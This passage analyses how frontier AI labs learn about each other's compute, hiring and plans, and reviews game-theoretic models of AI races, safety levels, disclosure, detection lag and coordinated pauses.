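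The filing was less clear about future capacity. In September, Almazora (2026) reported a total of $518 billion in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Parekh reported up to $750 billion from a draft that surfaced in October, including as much as $150 billion still under negotiation. Once the prospectus was public, Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Mowshowitz (2026) counted roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

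Much of that money may never be spent on computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of its commitments as conditional or terminable in an amended filing. From early 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' notice. A rival that took the headline totals as Anthropic's future computing power would be alarmed by capacity that depends on other companies' financing, buildings and goodwill.

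A prospectus can also disclose what a company intends. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not practise pacing (advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up) unless the rest of the industry did too. He also interpreted its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Competitors had heard Anthropic's executives discuss both subjects, but executives can speak more freely in an interview than in a prospectus.

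### What people take with them

Job advertisements are weak evidence of a lab's plans. If a lab advertises for engineers who can connect distant data centres, it may be planning to spread a training run across several of them. The advertisement appears months before any result, and anyone can read it. But it costs almost nothing to post, and it may stay up after the plan has changed.

Hiring from rivals reveals much more. In 2025 Meta hired heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other competitors to staff its new Superintelligence Labs. The competitors knew immediately because they were losing the people. They could infer that Meta thought it was behind and would pay a great deal to catch up, but not whether it would succeed. Meta gained employees who between them knew how several rival labs worked.

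If 90 per cent of a leading lab's research computing spending goes on something other than the final training run, a new hire who knows which experiments failed could save a competitor much of that cost. Denain and Wu tested a related prediction, that companies following the leaders should be able to skip much of the exploration and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fitted the prediction but Z.ai did not, and with only three companies in the comparison, the evidence is inconclusive.

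xAI tried to get a court to treat this kind of movement as theft. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Lin wrote that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who left for it at around the same time.

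Lin dismissed an amended complaint in June, this time for good. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced former xAI engineer Xuechen Li to reveal anything confidential about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that Lin also held that asking a new recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling addressed xAI's allegations against OpenAI and did not decide whether Li took anything. The FBI was looking into that in early 2026, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*.

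A lab is allowed to hire a rival's researcher, ask about their experience and draw its own conclusions from the answers, but not to get the researcher to copy files or hand over secrets. Contracts cannot control much of the knowledge that falls between these cases. For example, a researcher who has watched a method fail for six months will not suggest it at the next company, and will not have to explain why.

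Apple and OpenAI are now fighting over that middle ground, though about devices rather than AI models. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had recruited its staff and "extracted their knowledge" (quoted in Shultz, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2026). OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of learning about an unreleased device by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). Both claims are still allegations, but if both are true, each company learned about the other from people who had worked for both.

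### Leaks, accidents and rumour

Much of what outsiders know about the labs' finances comes from leaks. Epoch AI based its breakdown of OpenAI's computing in 2024 on reports in The Information and The New York Times. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the accounts showed that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

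In a leaked April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", OpenAI compared its computing capacity with Anthropic's. It put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4, rising to 3 or 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 or 8 by the end of 2027, Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. On those figures, Anthropic had 74 per cent of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates, measured in chips rather than power, give 68 per cent. The two sets of estimates may draw on some of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

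OpenAI had reason to stress its computing advantage. It wrote to investors just after Anthropic announced a powerful new model, Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Once the press reported on the memo, Anthropic could compare OpenAI's estimate with its own capacity and learn how accurate OpenAI's information was. If the estimate was too low, Anthropic also had to decide whether to correct it.

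Anthropic reportedly exposed draft material about Mythos by accident in March. It announced the model by the second week of April, so rivals had less than six weeks' warning. Such a draft is good evidence that a launch is coming, but the scores and the date may still change, and a company could leak one on purpose to worry its competitors.

Researchers at different labs also talk to each other, and a rumour can reach a competitor within hours. Labs have taken rumours seriously, including one in 2022 about a rival's chatbot. But a lab often hears the same rumour from several people who all got it from one source. In the earlier example with a 50 per cent risk of disaster, a lab needed to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would pause before it was worth pausing too. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent and hears from two people, each right 60 per cent of the time, that the rival will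 pause. If they found out separately, its confidence should rise to 69 per cent, just above the threshold. If both heard it from the same person, its confidence should rise only to 60 per cent. A lab that wrongly treats the two reports as independent will pause without enough evidence, and a rumour that the rival is racing can mislead it in the same way.

### How labs protect their secrets

Labs and their suppliers respond to this scrutiny by disclosing less. An earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. SpaceX deleted the figure before filing, but the financial data company PitchBook had seen the draft, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

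Lawsuits are another defence. Lawyers told Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that companies increasingly bring trade-secret claims against competitors and former employees because AI technology has relatively little other legal protection. Even a weak case may discourage engineers from changing jobs or make them more careful about what they say when they do. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI asked to pause its lawsuit for six months while it investigated further. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Judge Lin denied the request.

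A lab can conceal what it uses its chips for, but it can't conceal the buildings that house them, so rivals see the capacity and have to guess its purpose. This is a particular problem for a conditional pause. If a lab stopped training and used its chips to serve customers instead, the cooling fans would keep running and the site would look the same in satellite images. Rivals could also mistake a halt in construction for a pause in training. Satellites could see that construction of Fairwater's second phase stopped in January 2025, but that is no evidence that anyone stopped training models.

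The sources that are hardest to fake mostly concern size and spending. News of a rival's intentions tends to come from sources that are easy to fake, though the prospectus is a partial exception. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Source | Accuracy | Delay | Cost of faking | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | High for the model itself; only a minimum for what the lab has | Weeks to months after the lab finishes the model | High in private tests; low for scores the lab selects | Testing is lawful; training on the answers may break the terms of service |
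| Satellite images | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; nothing on use | Warning of a year or more; the latest image may be months old | Very high, since someone has to build the site | Lawful |
| Permits | Good on planned size, poor on dates | Warning of a year or more | Fairly high, since authorities check them | Lawful; often public records |
| Chip sales | Fair for a company, poor for a single site | About three months before the chips start work | High | Lawful |
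| Prospectuses and the contracts in them | High on past spending; weaker on future capacity | Months after the spending | High, because of legal liability | Lawful |
| Executives' remarks | Selective | Days | Low | Lawful |
| Job advertisements | Vague | Warning of some months | Very low | Lawful |
| Recruits from rivals | High on methods, until the knowledge goes out of date | Weeks to months | Fairly high | Hiring and general questions are lawful; inducing someone to hand over secrets is not |
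| Leaked documents | Often high, but written for a purpose | Days to months | Moderate | Reading press reports is lawful; the leaker may break a contract or the law |
| Accidental exposures | High on plans; details may change | Often some weeks before launch | Low to moderate | Reading what is openly online is usually lawful; breaking in is not |
| Rumour | Low, and echoes look like confirmation | Hours to days | Almost nothing | Usually lawful, unless it carries trade secrets |
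| Stolen files | Very high if genuine | Short | Moderate, since a lab can plant false ones | Illegal |

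## One-shot models of whether knowing a rival's strength raises risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It concludes that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's abilities, and even about their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this conclusion holds only for some kinds of race. Both models are one-shot, meaning every team chooses once, at the same time, and then the race ends.

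### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability *x*, which it can't change during the race. It then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. A team that wins with *s* = 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of a working, profitable AI and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the teams and measures how much worse it is to lose to a rival than to win. A team doesn't mind who wins when η = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when η = 1.

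Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, with every value equally likely. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

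### Why a close race drives safety down

The last case, public information, is the easiest to work through with two teams. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, and *s* the leader's safety level. The trailing team can accept defeat, which gives it *s*(1 − η) on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It then wins for certain, and its average payoff is almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

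*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − η), which is the same as *s* > Δ/η.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/η, its lead divided by the enmity, because a higher level would lose it the race and it has no reason to choose a lower one. If the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety without losing the race.

With an enmity of 0.9 and a small lead of 0.09, the trailing team would overtake a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5, because it would get almost 0.41 by overtaking and only 0.05 by accepting defeat. The leader would have to cut safety to get back in front, and both teams would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.09 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1. At that point the trailing team gets 0.01 either way and has no reason to continue, but with the leader's safety at 0.1, the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

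With a lead of 0.72, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.8. To overtake it, the trailing team would have to drop to 0.08, and winning would then be worth no more than the 0.08 it gets by losing. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

Both teams in the close race would do better if the leader could win with complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.1, and its rival would get 0.1 instead of 0.01. Lower enmity also helps, though halving it to 0.45 only raises the leader's safety level from 0.1 to 0.2.

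### The "curse of too much information"

When neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same safety level *s* and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth η*s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of success falls by ε. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(2η).

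A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong ones. Because the stronger team always wins, the danger comes from races in which both teams happen to be weak.

For two teams with an enmity of 0.9, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Ceiling on capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
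|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table, which is the basis for what Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. But frontier labs can't be ignorant in the way the model assumes, because they test their own models all the time. The assumption was less strange in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. For a lab in 2026, the useful comparison is between private and public information, and the result is mixed, since public information is slightly safer at the top of the table but twice as dangerous at the bottom.

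This is because disaster under private information is likely only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/µ². Under public information, disaster is likely if the two teams are close, and the probability of that falls only as 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are low, although their summary states the finding without that condition.

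### When the best score only probably wins

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Two nearly equal teams therefore have a strong incentive to cut safety, because even a tiny cut can turn a sure loss into a sure win. Real research involves more luck. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of graphite, which Enrico Fermi used to slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Soviet scientists had discovered earlier that graphite could do this but failed to apply the finding.

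Their model keeps the same rules but lets the weaker team win sometimes. They call the score performance, *k* = *x* − *s*, and give team *i* this chance of beating team *j*:

P(*i* wins) = e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version. Team *i*'s average payoff is

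*s*ᵢ × P(*i* wins) + (1 − η) × *s*ⱼ × P(*j* wins).

A team that leads by 0.2 in performance wins 60 per cent of the time if *m* is 2 and 98 per cent of the time if *m* is 20. Decisiveness also determines how much a team gains by reducing safety. If two teams are tied, one that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent when *m* is 2, which may not be worth the added risk of disaster. When *m* is 20, the same reduction raises its chance to 88 per cent.

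When no team knows any capability, both choose

*s* = µ / (2η[F(µ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1.

F(*c*) is the probability that a team's capability, after adding the luck of the race, is below *c*. With little luck, F(µ) − F(0) is close to 1 and the formula becomes the earlier µ/(2η). More luck shrinks this difference, so the teams choose more safety. For µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.80 when the best score is certain to win, 0.95 at *m* = 6 and complete safety at *m* = 2.

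Under public information there is no simple general formula, but one special case is easy. From the equations in an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, two teams in a dead heat each choose *s* = 2/(*m*η), again up to 1. With an enmity of 0.9, even perfectly matched teams stay completely safe as long as *m* is below about 2.2. For the small and large leads used earlier, solving the same equations numerically gives these results:

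| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a 0.2 lead in performance wins | Disaster risk, capability lead 0.09 | Disaster risk, capability lead 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 6% |
| 6 | 77% | 62% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 87% | 33% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 20% |

### Two effects of disclosure

When capabilities become public, teams may discover that they are far apart. The leader can then take more precautions, and a weak team that might otherwise have cut safety to try to win learns that this would probably fail. But teams may instead discover that they are close, and may then cut safety to gain a small edge. Whether disclosure reduces risk overall depends on which effect is larger.

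At high decisiveness, the harm from close races is larger. As decisiveness falls, teams that know they are close quickly become more careful, because a small edge no longer improves their chances much. Teams with only private information change more slowly, because they never learn that one side has almost no chance of winning, and so the weak ones keep taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their main example (µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9), the safer option switches at *m* = 6.

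Even above 6, disclosure does not always add much risk in this example, which uses the values in the second row of the earlier table. There, private and public information give almost exactly the same risk once the best score is certain to win. Disclosure therefore adds risk in races that are highly decisive but still leave some room for luck. With a larger µ, it would add risk even when the best score is certain to win.

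The row for *m* = 2 is an exception to the idea that distant rivals relax. The close race is perfectly safe, but in the lopsided race the trailing team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.78. A team that will probably lose has little to risk by cutting corners, and each corner it cuts raises its small chance of winning by a larger proportion. Telling such a team how far behind it is can make it more reckless, although the overall danger remains low.

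Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find something similar in a model where two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, the leading state pauses and the trailing one races to catch up. They also find that the danger is greatest when the states are nearly level, and that certainty about the technology encourages racing. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more situations, because neither state is sure that racing would succeed. Unlike the other two models, theirs allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. If it is bad enough, both states pause even when they are level.

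### How decisive is the race between frontier labs?

Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and a value of 6 doesn't correspond to any number of months or benchmark points, so the argument has to rest on how AI research works.

Emery, Park and Trager's draft contains the main case for high decisiveness. If labs make progress by scaling up known methods with more data and computing power, the lab that is ahead can expect to stay ahead, especially if powerful abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. AI that speeds up its owner's work, as OpenAI's Codex chief reported of Astra, would strengthen this effect, because a small lead could grow before anyone else caught up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view in 2024 when he wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. AGI, or artificial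 general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. His remark combines high decisiveness with high enmity, since it is partly about how bad losing would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the part about losing and argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing.

The case for a low value is that good ideas are hard to predict and can come from anywhere. The draft compares research to a search in which a lead in resources guarantees less as the number of possible methods grows. Training compute didn't determine which of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 was better, and Anthropic lost its November lead on Epoch AI's index within days. Three companies would be unlikely to stay so close for so long if small leads were decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that top labs regularly published their capabilities results and still invested heavily in safety, which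 Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict.

Both cases may hold, but at different stages. The monthly contest over released models looks like a race with low decisiveness, because a lab that falls behind in November can lead again in December. A final sprint towards AI that improves itself might be much more decisive. Decisiveness can rise as a technology matures, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so no government could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the work would take.

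They suggest judging how decisive a race is by how confidently the competitors expect rapid progress. Their paper cited a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every job by 2060. At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis both gave far shorter timelines, though their forecasts differed by years. By that standard, the people running frontier labs probably think the race has become more decisive, but they disagree about how much. Disagreement is itself dangerous, because a lab that thinks its rival believes the race is decisive may expect the rival to cut corners, and may cut its own in response, even if it considers the belief wrong.

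If decisiveness is low now but rising, the models imply that openness about capabilities is preferable today but will become riskier. This complicates policy because a reporting system designed for today's conditions might still be running after they change.

### When losing labs can cause a disaster too

The models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is doubtful for frontier AI, where several labs run models of nearly the same strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of both teams' choices. Each team then suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes less care. With an enmity of 0.9, µ = 1.44 and *m* = 6, and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 5 per cent when only the winner's choice counts to 48 per cent when both teams' choices count equally. Changing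 whose choices count in this way affects the risk far more than switching between private and public information does in most of the examples above.

Adding competitors can also raise the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 38 to 64 per cent, because the top two are more likely to be close. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the share that goes to speed grows with the number of firms. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

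They study market structure, but one of their findings depends on what rivals know. If a firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations, a team benefits from committing to more safety only if its rival knows about the commitment. When two teams are tied, with *m* = 6 and an enmity of 0.9, both choose a safety level of 0.37 and expect a payoff of 0.20. If one team commits to 0.5 and the other knows it, the other's best reply is to raise its own level to about 0.45. The chance of disaster then falls from 63 to 53 per cent, and the committed team's expected payoff rises to 0.24. If the other team doesn't know and stays at 0.37, the committed team expects only 0.18, less than if it had also stayed at 0.37.

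If the highest score always wins the race, even a visible commitment to safety can leave the leader worse off. A leader that was 0.09 ahead and publicly promised a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a rival that chose a level just under 0.41. The chance of disaster would fall from 90 to 59 per cent, but the leader's payoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.04. The leader would need another reason to make the promise, such as an agreement that also bound its rival.

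A windfall clause is an agreement in which firms promise to share part of any enormous profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this option to Armstrong and colleagues' model and finds that more information about capabilities often makes firms more willing to join. The knowledge that makes a close race dangerous can therefore also help firms reach an agreement that reduces the danger.

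### What a single move leaves out

Each team in these models moves only once, so it cannot stop partway, notice that a rival has stopped, or respond to a rival's restraint with its own. Fudenberg and Koh make this point about Armstrong and colleagues' race, and describe Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as adding market structure to the same static game. Because the models don't include time, they cannot represent detection lag or trust. Teams also cannot choose whether to reveal or exaggerate their strength, because who knows what is fixed in advance.

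The teams may lack information, but they never have false information, whereas much of what labs hear about each other is out of date or wrong. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. A leader with a real lead of 0.72 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If a false alarm persuades it that its lead is only 0.09, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

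The opposite mistake is dangerous too. If the leader is only 0.09 ahead but believes it is 0.72 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. A rival that knows the true gap, and expects the leader to know it too, chooses 0.01. The rival wins, and disaster is 99 per cent likely. If the rival had known about the leader's mistake, it could have won with a safety level of just under 0.71, and the chance of disaster would have been about 29 per cent.

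## Models in which labs can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms stop partway through the race and react when the other stops, which the one-shot models rule out. Both firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but a rival that continues will reduce those earnings. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, but the danger is over once both have stopped. The risk of disaster at any moment, called the hazard rate (λ), depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, the frontier, and never falls as the frontier advances.

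### Why instant news limits the race

Suppose that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A little more progress raises a firm's profits by a certain percentage, but it also puts all its future profits at risk. Early in the race, the gain usually outweighs the risk. If the risk comes to match the gain, the technology has reached a level, called the ceiling, at which a firm would rather stop than go on, even if it were sure that its rival would never advance again.

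A firm that reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped will therefore stop too. Suppose instead that both firms are still going when they reach it. Each can work out that if it stops, the other will see that it is the only one left and stop immediately. Each firm prefers this joint stop to going on, so in every equilibrium the frontier ends at or below the ceiling. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows that the remaining ones will see it, down to the last.

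Firms with perfect information about each other don't race for ever, but going to the ceiling can still be dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms divide a growing market by the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for the chance of winning, with a decisiveness of 1. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units, with a 44 per cent chance of disaster along the way. The ceiling for two level firms is 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if they go that far.

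### The cost of slow news

Until its rival finds out, a firm that has stopped loses profits to the rival's progress while its own technology stands still, and the disaster can still happen. Fudenberg and Koh make the detection lag random, with an average of 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. If ω is 4 a year, the rival takes three months on average to find out.

The effect is easiest to see when the hazard rate, λ, is constant. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* the rate at which it discounts the future. In an illustrative case, *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.45 and λ = 0.5, all per year. A firm's own progress then raises its profits by 65 per cent a year, its rival's progress cuts them by 36 per cent, and a year of racing carries a 39 per cent chance of disaster. In this case the race has already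 reached the ceiling, so each firm is willing to stop if the other does.

Measured in years of current profit, the three basic outcomes are worth:

- both firms stopped: 1/*r* = 10
- both racing for ever: 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8
- stopping beside a rival that never stops: 1/(*r* + λ + β) = 1/1.05 ≈ 0.95

If a firm stops first and its rival stops too when it hears the news, the first firm gets (1 + ω/*r*)/(*r* + λ + β + ω).

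| Average detection lag | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 month | 9.3 |
| 4 months | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 5.4 |
| 9 years | 1.8 |
| Rival never finds out | 0.95 |

Stopping first is better for a firm than racing forever only if ω is above *r*α/(λ − α + β), which here is 1/9. If the news takes more than nine years on average, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does best to race too. Endless racing is then self-enforcing and certain to lead to disaster eventually, though the firms can also stop together if each expects the other to. If the news arrives sooner on average, the race ends in every equilibrium.

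Nine years is far longer than any plausible lag between frontier labs. The figure is so high because a joint stop is worth more than five times as much as an endless race, so even a long wait for the rival's response, with heavy losses, is worthwhile. In this example, two labs that agreed about the danger and trusted each other to respond could end the race even if their intelligence about each other was quite poor.

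The firms might still not stop racing promptly. Each would prefer to stop second, because its profits would keep growing until it heard that the other had stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. With a one-month lag, stopping second is worth 10 and stopping first is worth 9.3. A firm won't hold out for long to gain 0.7, since it loses more of the value of a joint stop with every month that both race. Even if it knew exactly when its rival would stop, it would benefit from waiting only if the stop were less than about two months away. With a four-month lag, the gain from stopping second is 2.3 and the limit rises to about seven months, each of which adds a 4 per cent chance of disaster.

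Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. If detection is fast enough, the frontier's expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω, so this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

So far each firm has been certain that the other would respond. Fudenberg and Koh add a type of firm that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust, in this model, is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop at all. They call the type that never stops "crazy", but a lab that thought the danger was small would behave the same way.

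Two willing firms can end the race by both stopping on an agreed date, without waiting for confirmation. Alternatively, one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. Faster news affects these two plans in opposite ways.

When firms agree on a date to stop, each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. In the example above, a firm loses nothing by waiting for proof, because λ equals α and the extra profit from carrying on exactly makes up for the extra danger. A firm with any doubt about its rival therefore does better by waiting than by stopping on the date. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, λ is 1 and β is 0.25, so waiting does lower a firm's payoff. Having both firms stop is still worth 10, racing for ever is worth 1.18, and stopping when the rival never does is worth 0.74. A firm that waits when its rival has already stopped gets (1 + ω/*r*)/(*r*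 + λ − α + ω), which approaches 10 as news of the rival's stop arrives faster.

Now take a firm that gives its rival only an 8.3 per cent chance of being willing to stop. Their formulas give these average payoffs:

| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof instead | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
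| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, the plan to stop on an agreed date works. Checking whether the rival has stopped takes so long, and is so dangerous in the meantime, that a willing firm does better to stop on the date and hope the rival does too. With a one-year lag, a willing firm does better to wait for proof, so both firms wait and the plan fails. Stopping first isn't worthwhile yet either, so every equilibrium is an endless race. Cutting the lag from three years to one therefore removes the possibility that the race ends. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag drops to about six months.

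Fudenberg and Koh distinguish three levels of trust. At low trust, no kind of stop is worthwhile and every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling trust, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, so the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high trust, a firm that expects its rival to hold out would rather stop first, which limits how likely two willing firms are to race forever. To get the limit, the threshold odds that the rival is willing are divided by the actual odds, and the result is squared. In the bottom row of the table, trust is barely above the threshold, and the limit is 90 per cent, which is too high to be useful. At the same lag but with trust at 50 per cent, it falls below 1 per cent.

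Faster news lowers the trust a firm needs before it will stop first, but never to zero. In this example, the requirement is still 4.7 per cent when news is instant. The percentages are this small because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. The threshold in the earlier two-lab table was much higher, at two-thirds, because a joint pause there was worth only twice as much as a joint race.

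Two labs that each promise to pause once the other has paused are both planning to go second. Faster news makes those promises easier to keep, but one lab still has to pause first. With instant news and some doubt about the rival, an equilibrium rules out an endless race between willing firms only if one firm leads and the other follows. Labs in that position would gain more from settling who goes first than from a simultaneous pledge.

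### Pausing until safety catches up

*Racing to Ruin* treats a stop as permanent because rebuilding a firm's teams and infrastructure would be very expensive. But the slowdowns lab leaders discuss are temporary. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk soon backed the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down temporarily without a government making them.

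Each firm can now choose any speed between zero and its maximum, and change it at any time. Safety advances steadily at a fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, the hazard rate is positive and may rise as the gap widens. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up with them.

Keep *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.45, and let safety advance at half the firms' top speed, so *g* = 0.5. Suppose the hazard rate above the safety level is constant, and two level firms start exactly on that level. If both pace for ever, each gets 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) ≈ 13.3. If both race for ever, each gets 1/(*r* + λ − α + β), which depends on the danger. What they do falls into three regions:

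- **Racing only**, when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.025, or about a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster a year. Racing is then worth more than pacing, and a firm can secure that value by racing whatever its rival does.
- **Racing or pacing**, when λ is between 0.025 and (1 − *g*)α = 0.25. Both firms prefer pacing. At λ = 0.1, for example, it is worth 13.3 to each, against 6.7 for racing. But a firm that slows down beside a determined racer gives up its lead for a short spell of safety, so if both expect a race they get one.
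- **Pacing only**, when λ is above 0.25, or about 22 per cent a year. The danger is then so great that a leader gains from a spell of safety even if its rival never slows down, and racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

Pacing becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.025, whereas the firms in the earlier example did not want to stop until the rate reached 0.5. The threshold is lower because a firm that stops can start again. If stopping were permanent, a firm that carried on alone would pull steadily ahead and gain at the full rate α. When its rival can resume at once, a firm that breaks the pace never gets a lead and gains only α − β, which is 0.05. One way to sustain pacing is for both firms to keep the pace until either breaks it, and then race forever. The threat of a permanent race fails if neither firm can see the other's breach.

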